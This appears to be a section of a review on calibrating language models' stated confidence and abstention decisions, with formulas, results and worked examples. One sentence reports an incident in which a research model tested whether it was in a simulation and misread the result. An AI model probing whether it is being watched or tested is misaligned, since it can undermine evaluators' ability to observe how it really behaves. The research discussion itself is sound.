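The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy (62.1% on HotpotQA, against 63.0% with the ordinary reward). It also improved calibration on new tasks, where the ordinary reward had made it worse. But the expected calibration error (ECE) on those tasks was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. Training on mathematics produced similar results, with an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 for the ordinary reward. A variant first trained on worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty had a lower ECE on new tasks, 0.18, but its accuracy there fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

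The reward affected calibration more than the prompt did. Damani and colleagues told a conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty, and its expected calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they stopped the model trained for calibration from doing this analysis, its error rose only to 0.09.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows what this reward teaches. A hypothetical program picks a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and releases an answer only if the stated confidence q is at least t. A released answer scores 1 − t if it is right and −t if it is wrong. Averaged over all thresholds, the score is q × correct − q²/2, and doubling this gives exactly the calibration reward.

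The model therefore learns to state a number that would work well if something else acted on it. The reward doesn't depend on the model's own decisions about whether to answer. Two models that both state 70% and are right 70% of the time would get the same reward, even if one abstains when it should and the other answers even when a mistake carries a ten-point penalty.

### Wording that matches internal confidence

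Chatbots usually express confidence through wording, and people can't see the probabilities behind it. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposed measuring the gap between how decisively a model makes a claim and how confident it is internally. A model that is equally likely to give either of two contradictory answers, for instance, should hedge, but the paper found that models did this poorly. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak relationship between the assertiveness of GPT-4o's explanations and its internal certainty.

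Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, extended the measurement to 16 models and ten sets of questions. For each claim in a reply, a second model rates how decisive the wording is, from 0 to 1. The internal confidence is the share of twenty further replies that support the claim. The score for the reply is

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Suppose a model writes that Spain and Portugal signed a treaty at Tordesillas, "I think in 1494". If the place has a decisiveness of 1 and an internal confidence of 0.95, and the date has a decisiveness of 0.6 and an internal confidence of 0.7, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.1. The reply's score is one minus the average gap, or 0.925. Liu and colleagues average the scores over different levels of internal confidence, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5.

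Most of the models scored about that or lower when the prompt said nothing about uncertainty. Asking them to express it helped a little. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write longer instructions that gave examples of hedged wording and described an assistant good at judging its own confidence. This method, MetaFaith, raised models' average scores by up to 0.30 over prompts without any such instruction, largely without reducing accuracy. On questions about obscure facts, GPT-4o mini rose from 0.57 with the simple request to 0.75. People preferred the new replies to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

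MetaFaith needs no training, and the same instructions worked across all ten sets of questions. But a score of 0.75 still leaves an average gap of 0.25 between wording and confidence, and wording that matches the model's confidence can still misstate how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose a model answers 1494 in 19 of 20 runs, but only 60% of the answers it repeats that often are right. It should sound about 95% sure to match its internal confidence, but 60% sure to match its accuracy.

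Methods designed to improve one match can damage the other. Fact-and-Reflection, which prompts a model to recall relevant facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence, lowered GPT-4o mini's faithfulness on the obscure facts from 0.57 to 0.21. The 0.21 may partly reflect gaps in the data, because for replies that make a single claim, even the worst possible wording would score 0.25 if the average covered the whole range of confidence evenly. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's probabilities to fit its accuracy, lowered faithfulness in some cases and raised it in others.

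When a model's stated confidence can't match both its accuracy and its own behaviour, matching accuracy serves users better. Someone deciding whether to rely on the date needs to know how often such answers are right, and the model's tendency to repeat itself matters only as evidence of that. The case for faithful wording is stronger where nobody can measure accuracy, or where a researcher wants to know what drives the model's behaviour.

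### Training models to obey a confidence target

A model can also learn when to answer without ever stating its confidence, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls behavioural calibration. Stating a confidence target t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers in the prompt is meant to encourage this. Kalai and colleagues would like established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, to include these targets. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

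Ideally the penalty for a mistake would match the harm it does, but that harm varies between users and applications. Kalai and colleagues argue that even an arbitrary target is fair as long as the prompt includes it. If it doesn't, no single model can be best for everyone, because how cautious a model should be depends on the target.

One proposed audit compares a model's accuracy and error rates at different targets. This can miss bad decisions. Suppose the target is 0.9 and a model answers equal numbers of questions at 99% and 82% confidence. If it is well calibrated, 90.5% of its answers will be right, which meets the target, but it should have withheld the answers at 82%.

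Wu and colleagues tried to train one model to follow any target, but it behaved almost identically whatever the target was. He and colleagues later traced the failure to a common step in the training algorithm. The model answers each question several times. The algorithm subtracts the average reward for that group of answers from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

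| Target | Rewards for right and wrong answers | After subtracting the average | After dividing as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| 0.9 | 1 and −9 | 5 and −5 | 1 and −1 |

The division removes any sign that mistakes are penalized more at the higher target. Some of the difference survives in groups that include right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but such groups were rare. He and colleagues dropped the division. However, the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, so a few very large penalties could then dominate the training. They therefore multiplied every reward by (1 − t)^b and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. The factor shrinks gains and losses by the same proportion, so it doesn't change how confident a model must be for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining.

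The method worked on two open Qwen models trained on mathematics and HotpotQA. When the target for the smaller model rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. The model clearly responded to the target, although 81% is well short of 90%. On competition mathematics, abstention rose steadily even between targets 0.01 apart, and kept rising up to a target of 0.95, which was higher than any used in training.

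The ability carried over to some new subjects but not others. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, the larger model almost always reached its target accuracy. On the obscure facts of SimpleQA-Verified, it fell short of the target by 0.37 on average, over targets from 0 to 0.9. A model that got about 9% of its answers right at every target would have the same average shortfall. The larger model's overall score on SimpleQA-Verified was −0.132, so it would have done better by never answering.

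### Applying the threshold outside the model

Developers can have a model state its confidence and use a program to select which answers to release, instead of teaching the model to follow a target. A test of this by He and colleagues used models trained on Damani and colleagues' calibration reward. With results pooled over all questions, the program did slightly better than direct training with the smaller model (0.235 against 0.214) and slightly worse with the larger one (0.236 against 0.261).

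However, a program can't correct the model's stated confidence. With the larger model on SimpleQA-Verified, the program scored −0.311, no better than a model with ordinary training and no program (−0.309). The external threshold that Wang and colleagues applied likewise left every model below zero on Humanity's Last Exam. The models with calibration training also gave their confidence only in tenths, so a program couldn't distinguish a threshold of 0.91, which suits a penalty of 10, from one of 0.99, which suits a penalty of about 100.

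Getting a model to act well doesn't make its stated confidence accurate. Aggarwal's small model learned to decline unpredictable questions, but was still much too confident about the ones it answered. Developers who need both useful confidence estimates and sensible decisions therefore have to test each separately.

### Checking before an irreversible act

The threshold rule gives an agent two options, to act or to hold back. Often there is a third, which is to check first. Suppose an agent has confidence c in a conclusion, a right act earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ, and a check that always detects a mistake costs k. Acting at once has an expected score of c − (1 − c)λ. If the agent checks and then acts only when the conclusion is right, the expected score is c − k. Checking is therefore better than acting at once when

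k < (1 − c)λ

and better than holding back when k is less than c.

At 95% confidence and a penalty of 10, the agent is above the 91% threshold for acting, but checking first is still worthwhile if the deduction for the check is less than half a point. At a penalty of 100, acting at once would lose 4.05 points on average, whereas checking first would gain 0.95 minus the deduction. At a penalty of 1, even a deduction of a tenth of a point makes checking a waste. The penalty, λ, is lower when the agent can undo the act. For example, deleting a file by mistake does little harm if there is a backup.

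The strongest argument for making checks depend on the stakes as well as on doubt is that an agent that checks everything would be slow, and people would have to answer many needless questions. A good test should therefore include routine tasks and deduct points for checking on them.

Alignment should also require measuring what an agent does with the results of its own tests. In one of Anthropic's security incidents, a research model tested whether it was in a simulation but misread the result. Asking a clarifying question, as OpenAI advises, would have helped more than running another test, because a person running the exercise could have told the model that the system was real.

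### A self-assessment that can disagree

A self-assessment can catch only the mistakes it doesn't repeat. Suppose an agent reaches 100 wrong conclusions. If its self-assessment misses a fifth of them, 20 remain. But if 80 of them come from a misreading that the agent repeats when it assesses itself, 80 remain even if it catches the other 20.

One way to get independence is to use a second model. Damani and colleagues trained one to predict whether the first model's answers were right. On mathematics, the second model separated right answers from wrong ones better than the single model with the calibration reward did (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67), but it did worse on subjects outside its training (0.55 against 0.60). This approach also required training and running two large models.

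Damani and colleagues suggest that confidence may generalise better when it comes from the model that produced the answer, because that model can use the same internal information for both. An independent judge would lose this advantage. If it is given everything the first model had, it may repeat that model's mistakes, and if it is given less, it may miss good reasons for the answer. Their second model started from the same base model as the first, so it may have shared many of its weaknesses.

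These figures measure how well each method predicts accuracy, but a self-assessment can predict accuracy well and still fail to flag the mistakes an agent is about to act on. Researchers can test for this more directly by planting mistakes. They should also plant false alarms, since a self-assessment that rejects everything would catch every mistake.

### Whether agreement is a goal in itself

Should developers also require a model's words and actions to agree, or is it enough to get each of them right? Wang and colleagues argue that a reliable agent's actions should be consistent with its beliefs, and that a trustworthy model must act in line with its stated confidence. Supervisors can often see what an agent says before its actions take effect, so they need to be able to predict its actions from what it says. If an agent says it is 60% sure that a backup exists, its supervisor will expect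 it to check that the backup exists before deleting the original.

Agreement between a model's stated confidence and its actions is also a practical test, because researchers can measure it without knowing the right answers. Methods that worked on familiar benchmarks failed on obscure facts, and in ordinary use people may not notice such a failure for some time. A mismatch can be an early sign that either the stated confidence or the action is wrong.

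The opposing view is that agreement is only a by-product. If a model states accurate confidence and makes good decisions, there seems to be nothing left to require. The models that He and colleagues trained to follow a target abstain more when the target is higher, even though they don't state any confidence for their actions to agree with.

Rewarding agreement directly is also risky, as Agolli argued about conclusions and self-assessments. A model that states 70% confidence but answers at a penalty of 10 could earn the reward either by abstaining or by stating 95% confidence. Raising its stated confidence would leave its decisions as bad as before and mislead the user.

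But a model can state calibrated confidence and make good decisions without the two agreeing. Imagine that another model states 70% for all 100 answers and gets 70 right, but has an internal signal that divides the answers into two groups. In one group, 48 of 50 are right, and in the other, 22 of 50. At a penalty of 10, the model gives the first 50 answers and withholds the rest, scoring 48 − 2 × 10 = 28. Its stated confidence is calibrated and its decisions are good, yet half of those decisions break the threshold rule for a confidence of 70%. Making it act on its stated confidence would lead it to withhold every answer and score 0. It would be better to have the model state 96% for the first group and 44% for the second.

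A model's stated confidence should therefore be calibrated and also reflect the information the model uses when it acts. If it does, and the model weighs the stakes correctly, its actions will agree with what it says. This favours the by-product view as a guide to training, but agreement is still worth measuring, because a mismatch reveals that the 70% leaves something out.

An agent should keep to its stated confidence despite having a better estimate only when someone has approved an action based on that stated confidence. Suppose an engineer approves the deletion of a database because the agent says it is 99% sure that a backup exists. If the agent's confidence then falls to 90%, it should go back to the engineer, even if it still thinks the deletion is worth the risk, because the engineer agreed to a 1% chance of losing the data, not 10%.
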